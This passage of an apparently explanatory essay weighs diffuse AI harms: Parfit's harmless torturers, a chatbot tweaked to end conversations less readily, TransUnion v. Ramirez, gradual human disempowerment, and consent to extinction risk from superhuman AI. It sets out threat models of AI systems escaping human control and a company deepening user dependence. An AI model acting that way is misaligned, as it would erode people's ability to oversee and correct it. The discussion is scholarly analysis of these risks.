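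The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but each torturer can truthfully say that no victim would have noticed if he had not pressed his button.

Parfit thinks it absurd that the torturers could stop doing wrong by sharing out the work. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

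### A change that no user would notice

Suppose that 300 million people talk to a companion chatbot every evening, and its makers adjust it to end conversations slightly less readily. Before the change, a user had a probability of 0.1 of phoning a friend on any given evening. Afterwards the probability is 0.0999. (These figures are invented, and we can assume that the users would regret making fewer calls.)

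The average user makes one call fewer in 10,000 evenings, or about 27 years. But across all users the loss is

300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 30,000 calls

every evening, or about 11 million a year. Outsiders would have little hope of finding out. A researcher who compared two groups on a single evening would need about 140 million people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, which is nearly everyone who uses the product. She would need fewer people if she followed them for months, but probably only the company could do that.

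Parfit's victims are in agony, although no single torturer's contribution is noticeable, whereas here one company acts alone and each user loses almost nothing. The case would parallel Parfit's if this company and its competitors made 500 such changes over several years, each lowering the probability of phoning a friend by another 0.0001. The probability would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, so the average user would phone friends about 18 times a year instead of 36. That is a substantial loss, but each of the 500 teams could say, as the torturers could, that its own contribution was too small to notice.

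### Do imperceptible effects add up?

A thousand turns hurt the victim, so some of them must make his pain worse. Some people reject the arithmetic because pain is a feeling. They argue that if he can't feel any difference between 500 turns and 501, the last turn did not make his pain worse, and the same goes for every other turn. But if no turn made his pain worse, a thousand turns would not hurt him.

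Parfit replies that a pain can get slightly worse without the sufferer noticing. In 2011 the American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued instead that if someone asked the victim after every turn how much it hurt, his answer would have to change somewhere between "slightly" and "unbearably". No torturer knows whether his turn will change the answer, so each risks making things worse. Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such turn, since the boundary between two levels of pain can be as blurred as the boundary of dependence on a chatbot. She also objected to Parfit that if nobody would be any better off when one torturer stayed at home, it is hard to say what reason he has to stay there.

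This puzzle doesn't arise for the missing phone calls, because a call either takes place or doesn't. Nobody can notice a change of 0.0001 in a probability, but 30,000 people a night miss a whole call. These people are like the extra lung cancer patients in Hansson's example, who are just as ill as they would be if doctors could identify them.

A different objection is that trivial losses never add up to a serious one, however many people bear them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. He is receiving painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Most of us think they should interrupt it at once, no matter how many people are watching.

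Scanlon's example is a good reason to distrust some large totals. If the chatbot's makers had instead made its replies slightly longer, so that each user lost two seconds an evening, the total would be 600 million seconds, or 19 years, every night. That total is correct, but nobody would have lost anything worth complaining about, and a campaigner who announced "19 lost years" would mislead people. The objection has less force against the missing calls, because on one of them a woman might have told her sister about a lump in her breast. It doesn't apply to the 500 changes together, which took away half of each user's calls.

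We can conclude very little from the large number of people affected until we know what the small effect on each of them is. It may be a trivial loss, a small chance of a serious loss, or a small part of a loss that other people's actions are making serious.

### Which world without AI?

The 30,000 calls are missing only in comparison with what people would otherwise have done. In the invented case, we know what they would have done because the example stipulates it. In real life, once everyone has adapted to a technology, there are several possible baselines. In a town ten years after chatbots arrived, for instance, the average person might phone friends three times a month.

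| What we compare the town with | Calls a month (invented) | Apparent effect of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The same town before chatbots | 4 | 1 call lost |
| The town today if nobody had built them | 2 | 1 call gained |
| The town next month if they all stopped working | 1 | 2 calls gained |
| The town today with chatbots that encourage users to phone friends | 5 | 2 calls lost |

The first comparison attributes everything that has happened in ten years to chatbots, including changes that other technologies would have caused anyway. The counterfactual account of harm requires the second comparison, which depends on guesses about how people would otherwise have spent their evenings. If Wingårdh is right, there may be no fact about what they would have done.

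The third comparison is misleading in a different way. If the chatbots stopped working, people would be out of the habit of phoning, and the clubs where they used to meet might have closed. The more a town depends on chatbots, the worse it would fare without them, so a company could score well on this comparison by increasing that dependence. It is still the right comparison for a government thinking of banning chatbots next month. The fourth comparison is more useful for a regulator who wants a better product, and it is the easiest to make because the company can build and test both versions.

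Researchers can sometimes measure a technology's effects by comparing places that got it earlier with places that got it later. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived, compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. This method works only if somebody collected the right data before everyone had the product.

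It also matters whether one person gives up a technology or everybody does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that students on average wanted payment to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid to have everyone at their college leave together. A survey that asked each student whether she was better off with TikTok would have missed this, because she would have answered assuming that her friends were staying.

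After a generation, we can't compare how individuals fare with and without an AI system if the system affected who was born. Suppose that an AI matchmaker introduces most couples in a country. Nobody can say that these couples' children would have been better off without it, because their parents would have met other people and had other children. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone could still argue that the matchmaker made the country worse off, but not on the grounds that it made those children worse off.

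### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

American federal courts will hear a lawsuit only if the person suing has "standing", which requires a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and the court could probably remedy. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of a group of 8,185 people lacked standing.

TransUnion, which sells credit reports, offered businesses an extra check against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California, but the salesman refused because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife had to buy it. Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had been sent a letter like his about an alert between January and July of that year, and a jury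 awarded each of them more than $7,000.

The majority held that 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, could sue over the company's carelessness, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. This was close to defamation, a wrong that American courts have long recognised. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to any business during those months. The U.S. Supreme Court compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. The majority held that a risk of future harm is not enough for damages unless the harm happens or the risk hurts people in some other way, such as by causing distress. People can still ask a court to prevent a harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

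Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote for the majority, defended the rule as part of the separation of powers. He imagined a factory in Maine that illegally pollutes a neighbour's land. The neighbour can sue, but a resident of Hawaii can't, even if Congress passes a law letting her, because the pollution hasn't harmed her. Without the rule, Congress could let almost anybody sue almost any company for breaking almost any law. Private lawyers would then decide how strictly to enforce the law, although voters can't remove them and they have no duty to pursue the public interest.

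Justice Thomas dissented, and the court's three liberal justices joined him. According to Public Citizen's *Supreme Court Limits FCRA Standing in TransUnion v. Ramirez*, he would require people to show an additional injury only when Congress lets individuals enforce duties owed to the public as a whole. TransUnion instead owed each person a duty to handle that person's file carefully. He also thought it common sense that a letter linking someone to terrorists or drug traffickers does harm.

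Justice Kagan wrote separately that she would count a risk of harm as a concrete injury, according to the ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*. She asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had already sent out reports on 23 percent of the group in those seven months. The majority's argument therefore seems much stronger against the resident of Hawaii than against the 6,332 people, who had false alerts in their own files.

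Critics add that the ruling makes it harder for Congress to reduce risks. The legal scholar Beske cites a 2003 law that restricts what shops may print on card receipts. A customer whose card number is stolen can seldom prove that the thief got it from a particular receipt. But if customers can claim a fixed sum whenever a shop prints more than the law allows, the shop has a good reason to comply. Beske argues that the ruling prevents Congress from creating this incentive. Solove and Citron, in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, argue that the ruling severely weakens many privacy laws because they rely on private lawsuits for enforcement.

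A user of the invented chatbot would have a weaker case than the 6,332 people. She couldn't show that she had missed a call, and American courts have no tradition of compensating people for conversations that never took place. But the ruling only limits who can sue in federal court. Government agencies can still enforce the law, and the ruling doesn't imply that her loss isn't real.

### Who gets a remedy in North Carolina

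Legislators and officials can also find it easier to provide a remedy when they have an offender in mind. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI. They also examined 49 documents on governing AI, 31 from North Carolina and one from each of 18 other states. For the harms named in North Carolina's documents, they recorded the strongest remedy offered.

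| Harm | Strongest remedy in the documents | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made sexual images of minors, and altered private images | Criminal penalties and a right to sue | In force |
| Deepfakes that harm individuals | Criminal penalties and a right to sue | Proposed |
| AI in decisions about benefits | A person makes the final decision, but claimants get no new way to complain | Advisory |
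| Unequal access to AI, and lost jobs | Programmes such as training, but no individual right to complain | Advisory |

The state's plan for AI, published in July 2026, warns that software could compromise "the integrity of benefits eligibility determinations". As Gaikwad and colleagues note, this warning names no victim and no wrongdoer. It could easily have named a claimant whom the agency wrongly refuses as the victim, and the agency as the wrongdoer. Michigan's claimants show how concrete such a harm can be, so this warning is vague because of how it was written. Unequal access has no such obvious wrongdoer, because nobody in particular decided that a farmer with no broadband should have less access.

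Another North Carolina document tells agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but says it gives nobody a right to enforce this. Older laws let claimants appeal a refusal, but someone who doesn't know that software was involved in the decision has little reason to ask about it.

Gaikwad and colleagues cite the political scientist Deborah Stone, who argued that stories with a deliberate wrongdoer are the easiest to turn into policy. The table fits her view, but the researchers don't claim that it proves her right. Another bill before the legislature would regulate AI developers without accusing them of intending harm. The researchers studied one state closely, interviewed no ordinary residents, and finished before most of the plan's deadlines. Their interviews do suggest one reason why people with diffuse complaints get little. Some council members worried about who had been left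 out of the discussions, and one said, "The big gap is the average North Carolinian".

### Gradual loss of human influence

The most ambitious claim about harm without an event is that humanity could lose control of its future too slowly for anyone to date the loss. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic papers on large-scale risks from AI. They concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, but they recorded the papers' claims without judging their plausibility.

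One of their co-authors, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, has developed this idea into a theory of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). She contrasts a "decisive" risk, in which a superhuman system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In her accumulative scenario, AI makes manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks more common and damages trust, the economy and people's rights. None of these harms is fatal on its own, but each makes society less able to cope with the others, until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

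*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a decline that needs no final shock. Nor does any AI system have to seek power or disobey its owner. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to firms that don't.
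2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. Companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want, because ordinary people have less of the money.
3. Governments raise most of their taxes from AI rather than from workers, and use AI for administration, policing and defence. They no longer need a healthy, educated and cooperative population, much as some oil-rich governments can afford to ignore their citizens.
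4. AI systems produce and select more of what people read and watch, so ideas can spread without doing people any good.
5. These changes reinforce each other. Voters who want to restrain companies find that companies have more influence over the government, and that AI shapes much of the public debate.
6. Eventually people can no longer change course, and their needs may go unmet.

People can use the torturers' excuse at nearly every stage. A manager who replaces one accountant with software can truthfully say that this made no difference to humanity's influence over its future, and that her competitors would have done it anyway. Using the present as the baseline for harm is also a problem, because people might be richer than they are now for much of this process, and someone who cares only about their welfare would see a benefit until quite late. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence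 protects welfare, so people who have lost their influence can't count on keeping their welfare.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected on the forum LessWrong that this kind of failure is implausible if engineers learn, at little extra cost, to build AI systems that do what their users intend. A voter could then ask an AI adviser whether a policy would leave her powerless and get an honest, expert answer. This objection is serious, but it holds only if people can act on the advice. An AI system that faithfully serves a company will help it beat competitors that employ people, and the company's owner may understand exactly where this leads but be unable to afford to stop.

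Other critics doubt the first step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that many people will move into jobs supervising AI. If they are right, governments will have decades to notice and respond to a loss of influence, though they might still fail to do so.

People can also lose economic importance and keep political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a vote counts only while officials, police and soldiers respect the result, and that rulers have always needed the cooperation of large numbers of people to stay in power. Much of the dispute depends on whether laws and constitutions would still restrain a government that did not need that cooperation, and there is no close historical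 precedent.

Some critics, including Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, think that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. This objection applies less to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to sudden ones, because hers consists mostly of harms that already exist, such as surveillance and manipulation. Reducing these harms would do good even if they were never going to add up to a collapse.

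Smuha recommends dividing the rule of law into parts that somebody can check, and the same approach suits gradual disempowerment. Economists already measure what share of national income goes to wages, and treasuries know how much of their revenue comes from taxing wages. If both shares fell steadily as firms adopted AI, that would support the second and third steps, though it would provide little evidence about whether people could still change course. If AI systems did most office work but wages kept their share of national income, the argument would fail at its second step.

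## Can people consent to a risk that nobody can describe?

If AI companies weaken people's influence over their future, the companies could answer that people chose to use their products. Consent can make a risky act acceptable even when it turns out badly, as when a patient dies in an operation she agreed to. With AI, it is often unclear what people have agreed to, or whether anyone asked them.

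### What valid consent requires

Consent is valid only if the person giving it is competent, informed and free to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient consents to an act only under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch him during a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. A competent patient's refusal is final even if every expert disagrees, so a Jehovah's Witness may turn down a blood transfusion that would save her life.

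O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent to something under one description doesn't carry over to whatever follows from it. For example, someone may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news. If O'Neill is right, a signed consent form justifies much less than hospitals and companies tend to assume.

When researchers first try a new drug on people, the volunteers come close to consenting to an outcome that nobody has described. The researchers tell a volunteer that the drug may have effects they can't foresee. She consents to a gamble on unknown effects, which is a true description of the trial, though she doesn't consent to liver failure in particular. Her consent is valid largely because she can refuse, she can stop taking the drug, and the danger is mostly to herself.

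| Condition | Volunteer in a first drug trial | Adult user of a companion chatbot | Bystander to the building of superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Yes | Usually | Usually, but not if she is a child |
| Informed | Knows that some effects are unknown | Could know that the long-term effects are unknown | Could know only that nobody can describe the danger |
| Free to refuse | Yes | Yes, though less so once all her friends use one | No |
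| Able to stop | Yes, though some effects may last | Yes, though some habits may last | No |

A chatbot company could therefore get fairly good consent from an adult by admitting that nobody knows what ten years of nightly conversations will do to his friendships. But he couldn't consent on behalf of his sister, who may hear from him less. A developer of superhuman AI could be just as candid with a bystander, but the bystander would have no way to act on the information.

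### The consent gap

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) examines consent to the use of personal data in generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or speech. The paper identifies three problems. We can illustrate them with an actor who lets a company record her voice for audiobooks.

- **Scope.** The company's model could make her voice endorse a politician, give financial advice or utter hate speech. She can't evaluate everything it might say before she agrees.
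- **Temporality.** She may change her mind, but engineers find it very hard to remove the influence of her recordings from a trained model. Even if they succeed, they can't recall the clips that people have already shared.
- **Autonomy.** By agreeing, she gives other people the means to limit her later choices. A synthetic version of her may say things that she would never say, and listeners may attribute them to her.

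Pistilli and Trevelin call the result a "consent gap". People can agree to the first use of their data, but they can't meaningfully agree to everything the data will later make possible.

The scope problem may be less serious for the actor than it looks, because she doesn't have to foresee every sentence. Her contract could allow audiobooks and forbid everything else, and the political endorsement would then breach her consent. Pistilli and Trevelin mention agreements between an American actors' union and two voice companies that give actors some say of this kind, though they doubt how much protection the agreements provide. People have less protection if nobody asked them. Clearview AI, for example, built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs it had collected online without telling the people in them.

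These problems concern data rather than exposure to danger. Someone who has never given an AI company any data could still die in a disaster caused by its product. The voice actor can bargain over what the company wants from her, or refuse to provide it, but a bystander has nothing to withhold.

### Why a veto for everyone would stop everything

If we tried to respect bystanders' consent by letting each of them forbid any risk to themselves, neighbours would veto each other's cars and coal fires, and the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". The philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in their 2012 survey of the literature.

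The trouble extends beyond vetoes. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles against adding up small gains, like the one behind Scanlon's example of the trapped technician, would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. We could set a limit, perhaps one in a million, below which nobody needs permission, but Robert Nozick objected that traditional theories of rights offer no principled way to choose that limit, because they treat even the theft of a pin as a violation.

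Hansson reaches his own rule, that risks must belong to an equitable system, by repairing simpler rules one at a time. If a risk were allowed only when it benefited the person exposed to it, a resident of Stockholm could forbid a stranger's drive, because she gains nothing from it. If everybody may drive, though, each driver benefits from the same permission that endangers her. That reasoning covers only people who run the same risk, so Hansson also lets people exchange different risks. You might live beside a factory whose products you never buy, while someone in another town lives beside the factory that makes what you do buy. He also requires fair shares, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class, as long as the members of that class were slightly better off than they would be outside society.

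Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, doubts that reciprocity can justify this much. Some pedestrians never drive, and it is hard to tell whether all the risks people impose on each other balance out. He starts instead from two rights. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of significant harm without sufficient reason, and a limited right to do things that may endanger others. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she could afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition that the author dedicated to the owner's grandfather. She may drive past pedestrians if careful driving makes her sufficiently certain that she won't hit one.

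Steigleder requires a special justification for risks that could harm a great many people, even if the risks seem controllable, and he accepts three. The first is that the people exposed have agreed, and the second is that somebody's more important rights are at stake in an emergency. The third is that the practice prevents greater risks that nothing safer could prevent, that it leaves everyone's rights better protected overall, and that society supports the people who are harmed. Compensation doesn't excuse every danger. For example, an employer who could easily make a factory safer may not pay workers to breathe its fumes instead.

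A welfare agency could meet these conditions if it checked claims fairly and was quick to repay anyone it had wrongly accused. The builders of superhuman AI would find it much harder. They haven't obtained everyone's agreement, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. They would have to show that their work prevents some greater danger and that no safer option would prevent it.

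### Accepting the gamble beforehand

We could ask instead whether each person would have a good reason to accept the risk. Scanlon holds that an act is right only if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this view, called contractualism, we compare people's complaints one at a time. What counts as a complaint is less clear when an act might harm somebody but probably won't.

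Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends *ex ante* contractualism, which compares people's prospects before the act. The rival *ex post* version compares how they end up. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, restates Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors produce one of three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
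- The chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
- The selective vaccine keeps 999,000 children healthy but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know.

Following Rüger, let full health be worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The paralysing vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the chancy one is worth

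0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Any parent who thought only of their own child would choose the chancy vaccine. About 1,000 children would die, but the doctors could tell each family that they had done what was best for its child on the evidence they had. An ex post contractualist would choose the paralysing vaccine, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child who limps. Frick would also choose the paralysing vaccine if the only alternative were the selective one, because the doctors could not justify the selective vaccine to the 1,000 families on the list.

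Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on the list. Suppose a computer failure destroys it before anyone has read the names. As far as anybody knows, each child now has a 99.9 percent chance of full health, so Frick would have to permit the selective vaccine, even though the same children would die.

In a harsher example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one weak box, the hostage inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass will shatter and disfigure the hostages, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 rather than 10. If you know that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists tell you to spare her. If nobody knows who is in it, each hostage's expected value is about 9.62 with the fatal shot and 9.52 with the disfiguring shots, so on Frick's view you should choose the fatal shot. Rüger sees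 no reason why the right choice should depend on whether you know who is in the weak box.

This could let decision-makers benefit from not finding things out. A welfare agency that never checks which claimants its fraud model misjudges could assure all of them that a false accusation was unlikely. Frick has a partial answer. He defends acting in ignorance if learning more would cost too much, which wouldn't excuse an agency that can cheaply check a sample of its cases.

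*Ex ante* comparisons are also simplest if everyone faces the same odds, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that routine activities can't be divided into identical gambles. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds faults in both versions and proposes counting the harms people eventually suffer as well as the risks they have had to live with.

### A vaccine with unknown effects

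In the vaccine case, the parents know the probabilities. The chancy vaccine is better than the paralysing one as long as the probability of death is below 20 percent, because a 0.8 chance of a life worth 10 is worth 8, the same as life with the paralysis. If the doctors can say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 30 percent, the chancy vaccine is worth between 9.99 and 7, so nobody can say whether it is the better choice. One father might expect the risk to be 0.1 percent and accept the vaccine, while his neighbour expects 30 percent and refuses, and the evidence wouldn't show that either was wrong.

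The answer also depends on how bad the known harm is. Someone who has lived happily with a paralysed leg might value such a life at 9.9 rather than 8. The chancy vaccine would then be better only if the probability of death were below 1 percent.

If the doctors can't say what harm the vaccine might do, the parents can't multiply the probability of the harm by its severity. An unknown side effect could be a week of headaches, or it could be worse than paralysis. A mother might sensibly refuse to take the chance, but she couldn't use that calculation to justify her refusal.

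A risk of losing everyone at once raises a different problem, which exact figures wouldn't solve. An all-or-nothing vaccine might have a 99.9 percent chance of saving all million children and a 0.1 percent chance of killing them all. Each child's prospects are the same as with the chancy vaccine, and the expected number of deaths is 1,000 in both cases, so an *ex ante* contractualist should be indifferent between them, but many people wouldn't be. Some would prefer the all-or-nothing vaccine because it would probably kill nobody, and others would refuse to risk a whole generation. An extinction risk from superhuman AI resembles the all-or-nothing vaccine. Someone could reasonably accept such a gamble with their own life and still object to anyone taking it with the lives of all humanity.

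### The taxi and the drawbridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi carrying you and your two closest relatives. A drawbridge has started to rise ahead, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, so you would say no.

Häggström compares the driver with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. A useful product could do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives would be at risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people who might die. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

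He accepts that some risks are too small to worry about. If the probability that GPT-5 would end civilisation were 10⁻³⁰, he wouldn't object, since crossing a street is more dangerous. A probability of one in a million is harder to judge. It amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, which he thinks deserves serious weight. But he doesn't treat that number as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

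The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept for continued AI development. He put his own at 2 percent. Häggström doesn't reveal his, but he thinks the present risk is well into double-digit percentages, far higher than he would tolerate. He thinks developers should have to show that a system's danger is small before releasing it.

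Häggström also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to one model at a time. If each new model independently had a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Real releases aren't independent. A model that closely resembles a harmless predecessor is probably harmless too, so the true total would be lower. But anyone who sets a limit still has to apply it to the whole series of models, including competitors' models.

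Häggström shares Hansson's objection to individual vetoes, but he thinks companies still need collective consent, because he expects their plans, even if they succeed, to upset every part of the labour market and transform society. That consent would have to come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He sees no such elections at present.

This argument depends on how large the risk is. Häggström would let a taxi driver take a chance of 10⁻³⁰, so an AI developer who thinks the danger is about that small will see no need for an election. Häggström can reply that anyone who wants to impose a risk should have to prove it is small. That seems fair when the developers choose to take the risk and hold most of the information about it. But he doesn't say what would count as proof, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove the absence of a danger nobody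 can describe.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show that the release was right. Hansson imagines an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport crosses it, although the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but most of us would still say that she acted wrongly. A good outcome is only weak evidence that the danger was small, because it would also be the most likely outcome if the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent.

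### Use, delay and missing cures

Using a chatbot shows consent to the service it provides, but not to the risks of future AI systems. Defenders of AI companies can say that hundreds of millions of people have already consented by using chatbots. O'Neill rejects tacit consent in medicine because a patient who says nothing may be confused, tired or afraid to object, and using a product is better evidence of agreement than silence, since people do it deliberately. But a woman who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter hasn't agreed to the development of some future system that could escape human control, and her neighbour who has never used a chatbot hasn't agreed to anything.

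They also can't leave. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made fun of the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He wrote that we might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. People can sometimes escape a government they dislike by emigrating, but they can't escape a risk to the whole planet that way.

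A stronger reply is that delay kills people too. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a superhuman AI might learn to cure. In a 2026 paper on the best time to build such a system, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Aaronson's argument for accepting a 2 percent risk is similar, because he hopes AI could save humanity from other threats.

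These benefits may make the gamble a good one, but somebody still has to decide whether to take it. Even a surgeon who is sure that an operation is worth the risk has to ask the patient, unless he is unconscious and would die before waking. Most of the public can answer, although asking them would take months rather than minutes.

People's interests also conflict. Suppose that a superhuman system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone at once and a 90 percent chance of giving each person five extra years of life. If the company goes ahead, a woman who would otherwise live ten more years can expect 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 years, a gain of 3.5. A girl who would otherwise live 75 more years can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72, a loss of three. On Frick's view, the woman's complaint against stopping is slightly stronger than the girl's complaint against going ahead. If the system offered four extra years instead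 of five, the girl's complaint would be stronger. When nobody knows the real figures, we can't learn much from a result this sensitive to them.

The woman could add that she never consented to delay. No policy has everyone's agreement, so it seems arbitrary to require it only for building. Part of the answer is that people don't usually need permission to refrain from something. A chemist who stops working on a promising drug doesn't wrong the patients it might have cured in the way she would wrong someone by secretly testing it on him. Steigleder also gives priority to the people exposed to a risk, because the person who acts has power over them.

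This answer works better for a company that stops voluntarily than for a government that bans the work. A ban forces other people to stop, and the dying woman can fairly ask what justifies it. Supporters of a ban may say that a delay, unlike extinction, can end, but it won't end in time for her. So the lack of consent counts against both policies, though probably more heavily against exposing people to a new danger than against leaving them with an old one.

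### Consent to a process

Medical researchers often need permission for studies that nobody has planned yet. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people who gave blood and other samples for health research in general. They gave what ethicists call broad consent. They agreed to a type of research rather than to particular studies, under stated rules, with oversight and a right to withdraw.

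Broad consent is a sensible response to O'Neill's worry that people can't absorb all the information relevant to a large genetic database, a problem she argues more fine print won't solve. A donor can understand "a committee will turn down research that has nothing to do with health" much more easily than a list of ten thousand future experiments. But the donor has to trust the committee, and may interpret the rules differently than it does. In 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with insurance companies, despite earlier assurances that it would not. UK Biobank defended the sharing as approved health research on data that didn't identify anyone. Some donors may have thought they had agreed to this, while others thought they had been promised it wouldn't happen.

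A chatbot company could ask for the same kind of consent. It might tell users that it will keep changing the product, that outside researchers will publish what happens to people who use it heavily, and that it will undo any change the researchers find harmful. A user could agree to this without knowing what they will discover. That consent would be worth little if the company chose the researchers or could ignore them.

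The right to withdraw makes such an open-ended agreement tolerable. A UK Biobank donor can tell the organisation to stop using her samples, although this won't undo studies that researchers have already finished. A chatbot user can delete his account, although this won't bring back friends he has lost touch with. People could withdraw from the risks of superhuman AI only together, by having the system shut down, and the worry is that this might no longer be possible.

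Voters can also authorise a risk collectively. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and the plant has never operated. A country can therefore put a dangerous technology to its citizens and act on their answer, even after spending a great deal of money on it. But the vote fell far short of individual consent, since nearly half of the voters got the opposite of what they wanted.

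Austrians knew roughly what a nuclear accident was, but voters deciding about superhuman AI could hardly approve a particular danger. They could approve a process, such as which tests a developer has to pass and who may stop the work. They still couldn't consent for foreigners. A fisherman in Senegal, for example, would be as exposed as Americans but has no vote in American elections. A vote also wouldn't remove every moral limit. Steigleder holds that society may not sacrifice some people to benefit others, however many would benefit.

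### What people have told pollsters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against dangerous AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 other people have signed it. The signatures show that the concern crosses political lines, but not how common it is, because people who disagree weren't counted.

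Polls are better evidence of that. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published the statement, and reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Five percent supported fast development without regulation. In a British poll from January 2025, commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60 percent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Häggström cites Time magazine's article about this poll as a sign that a silent majority wants to slow down. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the issue, asked Americans a more general question in June 2025. Half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

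These results are hard to reconcile with a claim that the public has authorised superhuman AI. They are weaker evidence of what people would choose if they had to give something up. Hardly anyone will tell a pollster that a dangerous product should go on sale before it has been proven safe. A respondent might answer differently if the question mentioned that a ban could delay a treatment for her husband's dementia, or that another country might build the system first. The 64 percent also includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after sufficient testing and people who would never accept it, so we can't infer from it how many want a permanent ban.

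Asking people better questions and giving them time to think would help. A government could choose a few hundred citizens at random, let them question developers and critics over several weekends, and ask for their verdict on a specific rule. Their answer would be better informed than a response to a telephone poll, though the rest of the country wouldn't have taken part.

Refusal would be easier to establish than consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's refusal often counts even if she knows too little to give valid consent. If most people say they don't want anyone to build superhuman AI, a developer can't dismiss their refusal merely because they don't understand the technology. But a patient refuses treatment only for herself, whereas a majority that refuses superhuman AI also refuses it for a dying woman who wants to take the chance.

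## How should a catastrophe be judged when its path cannot be described?

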